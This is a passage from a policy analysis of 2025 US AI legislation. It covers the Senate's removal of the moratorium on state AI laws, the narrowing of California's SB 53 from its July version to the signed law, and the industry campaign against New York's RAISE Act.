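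Their most specific complaint about delay concerned a federal permit. Smith said that Microsoft could usually get local and state permits for a data center in six to nine months, but that a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers often took 18 to 24 months. When a senator asked what the companies most needed from government, in five words or less, Smith began with "more electricians". None of the four mentioned state AI laws in their answers. They objected to a patchwork when other senators raised it, but none gave a comparable figure for the delay that state AI laws caused.

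OpenAI had argued that American AI companies would lose their advantage to China unless they could make broad use of copyrighted work. In a written question after the hearing, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked Altman whether he was suggesting that the United States adopt an approach to intellectual property "more akin to that of China". Altman answered that the country should keep its existing law, including the doctrine of fair use. Blackburn represents Nashville's musicians, and she had already seen competition with China used to justify using what they regard as their property.

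### Four versions of the moratorium

The House put its moratorium in President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a large package of tax and spending cuts. The committee text, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". States could still have passed such laws, but would have had little reason to.

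Republicans chose this package because a budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, the Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about policy from budget bills. A plain ban on state laws looked likely to break that rule, so Cruz turned it into a condition on federal money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on such questions, accepted this version, according to the law firm Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025). The parliamentarian also asked for a rewrite late in June, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*, and Cruz then attached the condition to a smaller sum.

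| Version | Length | Effect on the states | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, passed May 22 | 10 years | No enforcement of state AI laws | Cruz rewrote it to fit the Senate's budget rules |
| First Senate version, June 5 | 10 years | States had to pause their AI laws to stay eligible for money from a $42 billion broadband program | The parliamentarian asked for changes |
| Revised Senate version, late June | 10 years | States had to pause their AI laws to share $500 million in new money | Blackburn and other Republicans objected |
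| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 29 | 5 years | As in the revised version, with exemptions for laws on children, likenesses and some other subjects | Blackburn withdrew her support on June 30 |

The change in funding mattered a great deal for California and New York. If divided equally among the states, the $42 billion broadband program would give each one $840 million, but the new fund would give each only $10 million. A state as rich as California could have refused $10 million and kept its frontier safety laws. Cantwell argued, however, that a loophole in the revised text still put the whole $42 billion at risk. If she was right, a state that enforced its AI laws might have lost far more than $10 million.

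Cruz and Blackburn announced their compromise on the last weekend of June. The Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* quotes the compromise's exemptions, which covered common law and state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But a state could enforce these laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

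That condition alarmed the people the exemptions were meant to reassure. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes a statement from more than 130 organizations, which pointed out that many of the exempt laws burden AI systems by design because legislators wrote them to deal with problems AI had created. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. A company could have argued in court that this burden was disproportionate, and if it had won, Tennessee might have been unable to enforce the law.

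The exemptions Cruz offered to save the moratorium covered many of the laws that were costing him votes, but not frontier safety laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian group that favored the compromise, wrote that it would probably have blocked a new version of SB 1047. Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center, another supporter, said in *Blackburn-Cruz ‘AI Moratorium’ compromise is a win for tech consumers* that a moratorium would shield Americans from "California and New York’s over-the-top AI regulations."

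### The vote of July 1

Cruz made his strongest appeal to fellow Republicans on Saturday, June 28, in an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service. He said that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would "give a massive gift to communist China" and "surrender the race for AI". He also said that chatbots would push gender-transition surgery on people who had asked for directions to a supermarket. He doubted that many Republicans were eager to defy President Trump and predicted, "We’re going to get it done."

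Two days later Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. She said in a statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). The Senate adopted the amendment shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted against it.

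The 99 votes for removal make the fight look more one-sided than it was. After the compromise collapsed, Cruz urged the Senate to remove the provision and admitted that many senators did not want to vote on it, as reported in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Senators who had supported the moratorium no longer had any reason to go on record for it.

Public positions before the vote suggest a much closer contest. The Texas Tribune reported that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats appeared ready to strike the provision, and named four Republicans, Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, among its most ardent opponents. Those four and all 47 Democrats would have made 51 votes, a bare majority. Susan Collins of Maine, another Republican, co-sponsored the final amendment and would have been the 52nd vote.

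Republican leaders also needed nearly all of their party's votes to pass the larger bill, which included tax cuts, and had little reason to risk any over AI. The bill passed later that day only because Vance broke a 50–50 tie, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Removing the moratorium had eliminated "a major sticking point" for some conservatives who were uneasy about voting for the bill, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

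### The reasons opponents gave

Objections to the moratorium most often concerned children. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (Blackburn, 2025) listed harms including AI-generated sexual abuse material, copyright infringement and copying of people's voices and likenesses. In the Senate, Blackburn said that states were protecting children and entertainers while Congress had failed to act.

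Other Democrats and state officials raised more everyday harms. In *AI Civil Rights Act*, a Senate speech on June 3, Merkley (2025) warned about weight-loss ads aimed at teenage girls, algorithms that deny medical care to elderly patients, and biased hiring software. (The Congressional Record attributes the speech to Jeff Merkley, but the speaker claims to have written a bill that is Ed Markey's.) By most counts, forty attorneys general from both parties objected to losing their power to enforce laws against deepfakes, spam calls and AI-driven rent increases.

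Many Republicans objected on principle to Congress overriding the states. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she could not "imagine destroying federalism" for ten years. Senator John Cornyn of Texas worried about what the moratorium would do to the broad AI law that Governor Greg Abbott had just signed there. Blackburn argued that states could try different approaches and Congress could later choose the best for the whole country. She accepted preemption in some cases, describing her own children's online safety bill as "federally preemptive", but she wanted federal protections in place first.

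Catastrophic risks hardly figured in the moratorium debate. For example, Cantwell's collection of objections to the compromise contains statements from 13 organizations and coalitions. The statements mention children's safety, self-driving cars, robocalls and dockworkers' jobs, but not mass deaths, biological weapons or loss of control. One of the 13, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had asked members of Congress to enact parts of SB 1047 after Newsom vetoed it, but in 2025 it argued mainly about states' rights, consumer protection and children.

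Catastrophic risks from AI did come up a few times. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned ads on Newsmax and Fox News streaming to remind conservatives of warnings, including some by Cruz, about superhuman AI "going rogue". At the May hearing, Smith mentioned the danger of someone using a model to create a pandemic or a nuclear weapon, but he was discussing export controls. Cruz used the word "catastrophic" to describe losing the race to China, as Fox Business reported in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

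The vote is therefore weak evidence that senators supported frontier safety laws. It shows that they would not give up popular laws on children and deepfakes to get rid of unpopular ones elsewhere. SB 53 and the RAISE Act benefited because the moratorium treated all these laws alike. A proposal aimed only at frontier laws would have tested the catastrophe framing directly, but the Senate never voted on one.

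### Why the warning about China failed

Some opponents of the moratorium accepted that the United States was racing China on AI. Seventeen Republican governors wrote that they "fully recognize" the importance of AI in the country's competition with Communist China, but added that "America should not sacrifice the health and safety and prosperity of its people". Cantwell read their letter to the Senate, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans’ Big Beautiful Bill*. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, likewise said he wanted America to be "AI dominant" without leaving consumers behind.

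The governors also presented the states as opponents of China, pointing out that some had banned Chinese-affiliated companies from buying farmland. Cantwell argued that the moratorium would stop states from acting against Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek. By the end of the debate, both sides claimed to be tougher on China, which made it hard for Cruz to use the issue to hold Republicans together.

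Cruz's argument also fit the moratorium badly. The argument about racing China is most plausible for laws that slow the training or release of frontier models, and no such state safety law was in force. Most of the laws that the moratorium would have suspended had little to do with the race. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops companies from copying a country singer's voice, seems unlikely to help China gain on the United States. Cruz replied that the moratorium would not suspend the ELVIS Act because it excluded "any law of general applicability". Skrmetti, who enforced Tennessee's laws, publicly disagreed on June 27, writing that the moratorium's definitions were still too broad.

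The lack of federal rules probably hurt the moratorium just as much. The bill contained no federal standard for AI, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed it would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told StateScoop that preemption might have had a role alongside a substantive federal law, but that it was "completely unreasonable" to suspend the states' laws on the promise that Congress would act later. The industry's witnesses in May had also asked for a federal framework, so the moratorium offered less than they had said they wanted.

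Distrust of technology companies also gave conservatives another reason to object to the moratorium. MarketBeat reported that conservatives who believed social media companies had suppressed speech during the pandemic did not want to give the industry a free pass on AI. Blackburn, who was also concerned about children and musicians, said the provision would let "Big Tech" exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives".

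### How supporters explained the defeat

Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He blamed "outside interests" and listed others who "hated the moratorium", including China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed it.

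Outside groups did campaign hard, from the Teamsters to the National Association of Evangelicals, and the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress were on the same side. But Cruz's claim about an easy victory is doubtful. Even without Blackburn, all 47 Democrats plus Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins would have made 51 votes to remove the provision. Cruz could have won narrowly if the exemptions had satisfied one or two of those Republicans.

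After the vote, Daniel Castro, who directs the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, still argued that to beat China the United States must not "shackle its AI companies with a patchwork of conflicting state regulations." The Reason Foundation thought the House had provoked a backlash by seeming to override all state authority over AI. It thought a law that protected only the development of models, and let states regulate harmful uses, might still pass.

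Even that could be difficult, as Vance's doubts suggest. In the podcast interview in which he criticized California, he said that if the federal government was not protecting artists, the moratorium would stop states from protecting them too. He said he usually had strong views but could "kind of go both ways on this". Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was more determined. Inside Privacy quoted him after the vote as saying, "We’re still gonna work it".

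## SB 53: a narrower bill and a route to federal compliance

Until July 2025, SB 53 was a modest bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, and the state Senate had passed it 37–0, according to LegiScan. On July 8, a week after the US Senate struck the moratorium, Senator Wiener's amendments expanded it into a transparency bill for frontier developers. An Assembly committee strengthened it the following week, legislators cut it back in early September, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 29.

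### The working group's report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to study how California should govern frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li, who had argued publicly against the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) set out the group's conclusions in June. It took no position on any bill. It called its approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose what they know about their models' risks and outsiders should be able to check.

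Opponents of SB 1047 had mostly treated safety rules as harmful to innovation. Bommasani and colleagues argued that careful policy could reduce risks and help the industry, partly by building public trust. They cited a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

They also expected disclosure to change how companies compete, because customers and critics could see who was neglecting safety if companies had to publish their safety measures and outsiders verified them. They called this a "race to the top", in a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July. They added that companies able to show they followed best practices might face less legal risk.

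This reasoning depends on the verification, because without it a company can benefit from looking careful without doing the work. The historical cases, including tobacco companies that hid what they knew about lung cancer, are good evidence that secrecy can hurt the public but weaker evidence that disclosure helps an industry grow, which is what opponents doubted.

The report also gave some support to the patchwork argument. It called for states to try new policies while working toward "harmonization across jurisdictions", which it described as critical to reducing the burden on developers.

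### From liability to disclosure

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report's emphasis on transparency "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener. Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor, presented the July amendments as a way to write the group's recommendations into law.

SB 53 replaced SB 1047's duties to test models and take reasonable care with a duty to publish precautions and follow them. Suppose a company's only test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons is to question it for an afternoon. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that this was not reasonable care. Under SB 53, the company could probably comply by describing the test in its framework, carrying it out and publishing a summary. The state could not require a better test, even if scientists criticized this one.

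SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement in stages. The July version required a large developer only to disclose whether it could carry out a shutdown, and the final law does not mention shutdown.

SB 53 also gives the state less access to information than SB 1047 would have, since SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see unredacted safety documents. Under SB 53, companies can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if they describe and justify the redactions. They must keep the full text for five years, but the San Francisco Public Press pointed out that the law gives the government no authority to review what they removed.

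Disclosure could still strengthen liability indirectly. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that published policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in later lawsuits. If four developers test for a danger and a fifth does not, a victim's lawyer can use the four companies' documents against it.

### What legislators cut in September

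The bill was at its strongest in mid-July. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the Assembly privacy committee had added outside audits despite the industry's objections. The committee's July analysis compared developers assessing themselves to students grading their own exams.

By September 5, legislators had removed the audits and much else. The table compares the mid-July bill with the text Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It covers some of the changes that committee staff said in their September analysis were meant to answer opponents.

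| Provision | Mid-July version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which a developer has the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations | $1 million for any violation |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
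| Cyberattacks that count toward catastrophic risk | Those a model conducts or assists | Those a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
| Contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Protected as whistleblowers | Not protected |
| Updating the definition of a large developer | The attorney general, by regulation | The Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| City and county rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks | Allowed | Barred, if adopted since the start of 2025 |

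Several of these changes match specific requests. In July a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill covered risks that were not new, because existing software could already "assist in a cyberattack". The final law removed assistance with cyberattacks, so if criminals use a model's advice to black out a city, the attack doesn't count toward catastrophic risk as long as people direct it. Wiener had named attacks on critical infrastructure among the dangers when he promoted SB 1047.

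The coalition also opposed giving the attorney general "unfettered" power to decide who was covered, and legislators removed that power. It asked legislators to let companies submit the model cards they already publish, which describe a model's abilities and limits, instead of a separate report, and legislators agreed.

The coalition also wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, but legislators kept the revenue test and raised the threshold. The higher threshold better fits the objections of the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, which had complained about the burden on startups. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics might miss small companies with risky models. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations but did not mention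 this difference or the missing audits.

SB 53's bar on local rules applied the patchwork argument within California. San Francisco, for example, could not require AI companies to have their catastrophic-risk plans audited. The Legislature restricted cities much as the moratorium would have restricted states, but it set its own safety rules at the same time.

### When a company must report stolen weights

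If hackers copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the July version would have required the developer to report the theft to the attorney general within 15 days of discovering it. The final law requires no report to the state in that case. If the thieves later used the model to make a pathogen and someone fell ill, the theft would have resulted in bodily injury and the developer would have to report it, assuming it learned of the connection.

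By then the report may be too late to help. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone who fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to civilization, said theft of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag". Early notice would give officials time to look for the thieves, for instance, or warn laboratories that make synthetic DNA.

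The July wording covered any unauthorized access to the weights, including by a curious employee who copied nothing. A company could reasonably worry that reporting every intrusion would reveal its weaknesses or overwhelm the state with minor cases, but legislators could have limited reports to actual theft or a serious risk of harm. Anyone who fears losing the AI race to China should also want officials to hear quickly about stolen weights, and the September wording makes that less likely. Companies can still report incidents to the FBI or the state voluntarily.

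Whistleblower protection uses a slightly different definition of a critical safety incident, which looks like a drafting leftover. Under that definition, theft of weights also counts if it causes property damage or loss. An employee whose job is to prevent such a theft could therefore qualify for protection even though the developer would not have to report the theft.

The September amendments also removed a reporting requirement that did not depend on theft. The July version would have required a large developer to report, within 15 days, the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in the company's own safety protocol. OpenAI had written that April that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Under the final law, the state may instead learn that a model has reached such a threshold from the summary published with a new model,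 or from a confidential summary of risks from internal use, which large developers normally send every three months.

### Who would notice a broken promise

Under the July version, the auditor would have assessed each year whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance. The auditor would then have sent the attorney general a short summary.

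The second question mattered because a company that must keep its own promises has a reason to make vague ones. If a company's framework commits it to "appropriate safeguards", almost any safeguard might satisfy that commitment. An auditor would have had to point this out. Without one, the attorney general has to spot the problem in the published framework and persuade a court that the framework falls short of the law's requirements.

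Opponents of audits argued that few qualified auditors existed and the field lacked agreed standards. The committee had responded by delaying the requirement until 2030 so that a market could develop. Legislators could have postponed it again if too few auditors appeared, but they removed the requirement instead.

Transformer concluded that enforcement now depended more on "trust" than "verify", and especially on insiders who speak up. The final law protects fewer of those people than the July version would have. Its new protections cover employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, but not outside testers. Legislators also dropped the July version's ban on contracts that stop a company hired to assess catastrophic risks from telling the attorney general about them.

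This went further than the Chamber's coalition had requested. The coalition had objected to calling contractors "employees" because that could cause legal confusion, but it suggested the term "covered person" to include both contractors and employees. Legislators instead adopted "covered employee", which left contractors out. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law.

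### The smaller maximum fine

The cut from $10 million to $1 million did not make the penalties uniformly weaker. In the July version, an accidental violation that endangered nobody, such as a late report, carried a fine of up to $10,000, and a first offender could avoid it by fixing the problem within 30 days. A deliberate but harmless violation carried a fine of up to $100,000. A first deliberate violation that created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe carried up to $1 million, and only later violations of that kind carried up to $10 million.

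The final law lets a court impose up to $1 million for any of these, depending on severity. The cap fell for the worst repeat offenders, stayed the same for a first dangerous and deliberate violation, and rose for the rest. The Chamber's coalition had asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, but the final law dropped the 30-day period altogether. In September, coalition members complained about a possible $1 million fine for a "paperwork error".

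The San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine under SB 53 for an event that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 a life. This is misleading, because the bill fines companies for violations such as failing to publish, report or follow their frameworks, and it leaves other legal claims open, so the victims' families could still sue. But $1 million is a small deterrent for the five Bay Area companies the newspaper counted as covered, which together were worth nearly $5.7 trillion.

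### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On August 11, between the July and September versions, OpenAI proposed a different way to limit the burden. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Chris Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or reached a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He pointed out that OpenAI had announced it would sign the code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models. He did not mention SB 53 by name.

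Lehane made all the main arguments against state bills in two pages. He warned of duplication, inconsistent standards and a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", a reference to the state's environmental review law, which builders often blame for delays. He also wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened American rivals. He asked readers to imagine "how hard it would have been during the Space Race" if regulations had impeded California's aerospace industry.

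The comparisons fit a law that makes companies wait for permission, but SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases the model. The letter's reasoning about China was also odd, because supporters of the moratorium had said that European-style rules would help China win, while Lehane offered Europe's code as a substitute for California's rules. Lehane himself said the code already imposed requirements similar to many that California was considering. If so, a company that followed it would have little extra work under SB 53.

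His better argument was that federal agencies can run tests a state cannot, because some need classified information and national security expertise. But SB 53 does not require California to test models, so a company can work with federal testers and still publish a safety framework.

The proposal would have reduced what the public could see. Transformer noted that the European code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in the article, called OpenAI's interest in harmonizing the rules "very disingenuous", because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

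### What the federal pathway allows

SB 53's federal compliance pathway covers much less than OpenAI had proposed.

| | OpenAI's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What can count as compliance | The European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency | A federal law, regulation or guidance document that California has designated |
| State duties it can satisfy | All of them | Incident reporting |
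| What the developer must do | Sign the code or agreement | Declare that it will use the federal standard, then meet it |
| If the developer breaks the outside rules | Not addressed | It has violated California law |

The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports, decides which federal standards on catastrophic risk are close enough to California's. A federal deadline of ten days would probably qualify, but one of six months would not. If the federal government later weakens a standard so that it no longer qualifies, the office must withdraw the designation.

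A federal standard can qualify even if it does not require companies to report to California. A developer could then tell only a federal agency about an accident in Los Angeles, and the state would depend on that agency to pass the information on. Companies would benefit from filing one report instead of two. They would still have to publish their frameworks and model reports under state law.

Neither arrangement in OpenAI's letter would qualify, because the European code is not federal and a voluntary testing agreement is not a law, regulation or guidance document. Developers can still use the code when they write their frameworks, since SB 53 requires them to explain how they incorporate international standards.

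The timing is consistent with OpenAI's influence but does not prove it. Legislators added the federal pathway between the committee's July 16 text and the September 5 version, within a few weeks of the letter. But the working group had already called for harmonization in June, and Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the late negotiations included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener's staff said they could not explain who had asked for individual edits.

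Newsom's office is at least as likely a source as OpenAI. In the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". OpenAI had written to Newsom rather than Wiener, so it could also have influenced the bill through him. Either way, OpenAI got very little of what it had requested.

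### Anthropic's support and the remaining opponents

Anthropic was not on the committee's July list of supporters but had endorsed the bill by September. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington." It also cited competition as a reason for a law. Without one, it wrote, companies might weaken their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals, but if all of them had to disclose the same things, none would gain by stopping.

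Anthropic had a commercial reason to favor SB 53, though that does not make its argument wrong. It already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the law would require few changes from it while holding competitors to similar practices.

SB 53 faced much less organized opposition than SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organizations had registered against SB 1047. The committee's September list for SB 53 has nine opponents, four of which would have dropped their opposition if the bill were amended further. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes.

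The Chamber's coalition thanked Wiener for the improvements but still wanted clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for models that others had modified. It also opposed the new whistleblower rules and doubted that the state could keep confidential reports safe from hackers. In its letter, the coalition cited DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful and risky models, not as a warning that regulation would help China. It objected that SB 53 left such companies out, which implies that the law should cover more startups.

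Some legislators still worried about the economy. At the September 11 hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon, a Republican, asked Wiener how lawmakers could know the bill would not stifle innovation. He replied that a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction, and then "you could really see the squelching of innovation". He called SB 53 "very light touch". The Assembly passed it the next day, 59–7.

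### Newsom's reasons for signing

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) said the law balanced innovation with public safety and could be a blueprint for other governments while the United States lacked national standards. He accepted the patchwork argument only if Washington adopted standards at least as protective as California's, in which case the state should make sure that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". He said SB 53 did this through its incident-reporting pathway. He encouraged legislators to align the law with future federal standards, provided they kept its "high bar".

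The message mentions national security as a matter for joint work with the federal government, but it does not mention China. OpenAI had cited national security as a reason for California to defer to federal and international frameworks, while Newsom cited it partly to justify state oversight.

The Office of the Governor also repeated a figure from Newsom's veto message, that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California. This time Newsom said the state had "proven" that it could regulate while its AI industry thrived. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so the figure was not evidence of how the bill would affect the industry.

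### A workable compromise or an emptied bill

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes offered qualified praise, saying the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, doubted that disclosures about biological risks would make most Americans trust AI companies. But he told Transformer that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing."

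People who see SB 53 as a workable compromise can point to the duties that opponents failed to remove. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and follow them, and a company that misleads the public about catastrophic risk can face a fine. Before SB 53, a company could abandon its own safety policy without breaking a law written for frontier AI. The bill became much stronger between June and September, because the version the state Senate passed in May had none of these duties.

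The other reading starts from the July version of the bill. Over the next seven weeks, amendments removed its audit requirement, its protection for outside testers and the duty to report thefts that had not yet hurt anyone. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that intense lobbying had weakened the bill and that nobody in the Capitol had taken credit for the late edits.

The compromise reading is more convincing on disclosure than on verification, where the critics have the stronger case. Outside experts will now be able to examine a careful company's documents, and a reckless company may expose itself by publishing a poor plan. But a company that publishes a good plan and ignores it could go undetected for a long time. Congress or a later California legislature could restore the audits without changing the rest of the law, since the July version required auditors to check little more than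 whether a company had kept its own promises.

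## The RAISE Act: how New York's bill was rewritten to match California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's SB 53, on June 12, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it when Newsom signed SB 53 in September. She signed it in December, but only after its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to replace nearly all of it with language from California's law.

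### The bill that passed in June

Bores had worked at the software company Palantir before entering politics. He sent a first draft to the major AI developers in August 2024 and a second that December, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025). Some companies sent detailed comments. Bores complained that California venture capital firms sent none and then spent money to kill the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He said he wrote the bill because AI companies had not kept the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

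The June bill barred a large developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Bores said opponents fought this provision fiercely. He compared it to a rule that would have stopped tobacco companies from selling cigarettes they knew caused cancer. The provision could have stopped a company from releasing a model that its own tests showed could help a novice make nerve gas. SB 53 lets the company release such a model if the company's own safety framework allows it.

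Developers would also have had to report within 72 hours any safety incident, such as a theft of model weights, that gave "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of critical harm, even if it had hurt nobody. The attorney general could have read a company's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Companies would have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

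These duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which has no revenue but may be training very large models. Under SB 53's revenue test, such a company would have only the lighter duties.

### The campaign for a veto

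The trade associations began opposing the bill in May, when the Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice and others signed a letter to legislative leaders, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They objected to yearly outside audits and to fines that rose with a company's spending on computing. Neither provision was in the version that passed a month later. The timing is consistent with a concession to the associations, but Bores was also taking comments from developers, and nothing public shows whose objections led to the changes.

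The signers also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed research project at New York's universities, if powerful models were so dangerous. The question was fair, because a university's model could be as dangerous as a company's. The enacted law still exempts Empire AI.

CCIA and NetChoice asked Hochul for a veto on June 17, and the Chamber of Progress did the same. A day later, Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, said several bills, including the RAISE Act, would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI." It did not ask for a veto in that statement and said it supported a "thoughtful, balanced approach" to regulation.

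The advertising came mainly from the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Y Combinator also supported the push for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). The network also sent New Yorkers text messages. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the ads and texts made it sound as if the act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". Transformer found that by early October the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that went to Google ads about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than 6 million times.

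Some of the campaign's claims were wrong. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, an American Innovators Network web page with a form for contacting Hochul, said the $100 million threshold counted all of a company's research over its entire life, "So every startup will eventually be covered." The bill counted only the final training runs of frontier models, so a startup could have spent $10 million a year on smaller models for twenty years without being covered.

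CCIA (2025) said the bill would eliminate "legal protections that developers currently use" to manage the risk of misuse. This resembles an objection to SB 1047, which would have voided contracts that shifted liability to others. The June version of the RAISE Act had no such clause.

### What opponents said about New York and about China

Opponents who addressed Albany talked mostly about New York's economy. The May letter cited the state's more than 2,000 AI startups but did not estimate how many had spent $100 million training a frontier model. The American Innovators Network claimed on its web page that "hundreds of thousands" of jobs were at risk, while an ad on X put the number at "thousands". The web page gives no calculation for the larger figure.

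The relocation argument also reappeared, with the same contradiction. In a May letter, CCIA and its allies objected that the bill would regulate developers across the country "irrespective of their physical location". In June, CCIA warned that the bill would force many projects to shut down or "move out of state". If the first complaint was right, moving would not have helped. The May letter's other warning, that companies might hesitate to offer advanced tools in New York, was more plausible, because companies could have avoided some of the bill's duties by withholding a model from New Yorkers.

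None of these opponents mentioned China in the May letter, the network's web page or the June statements from CCIA and Tech:NYC. NetChoice came closest when Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, warned of "ceding American leadership" as other nations adopted more pragmatic rules, with consequences for national security. The warning took up half a sentence in a three-page letter about liability, vague standards and free speech.

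The explicit warnings about China came from people addressing a national audience. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed Bores's run for Congress, said laws like the RAISE Act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership." The difference probably reflects the audience, since voters can blame a governor for lost jobs in the state but hardly for China's progress in AI.

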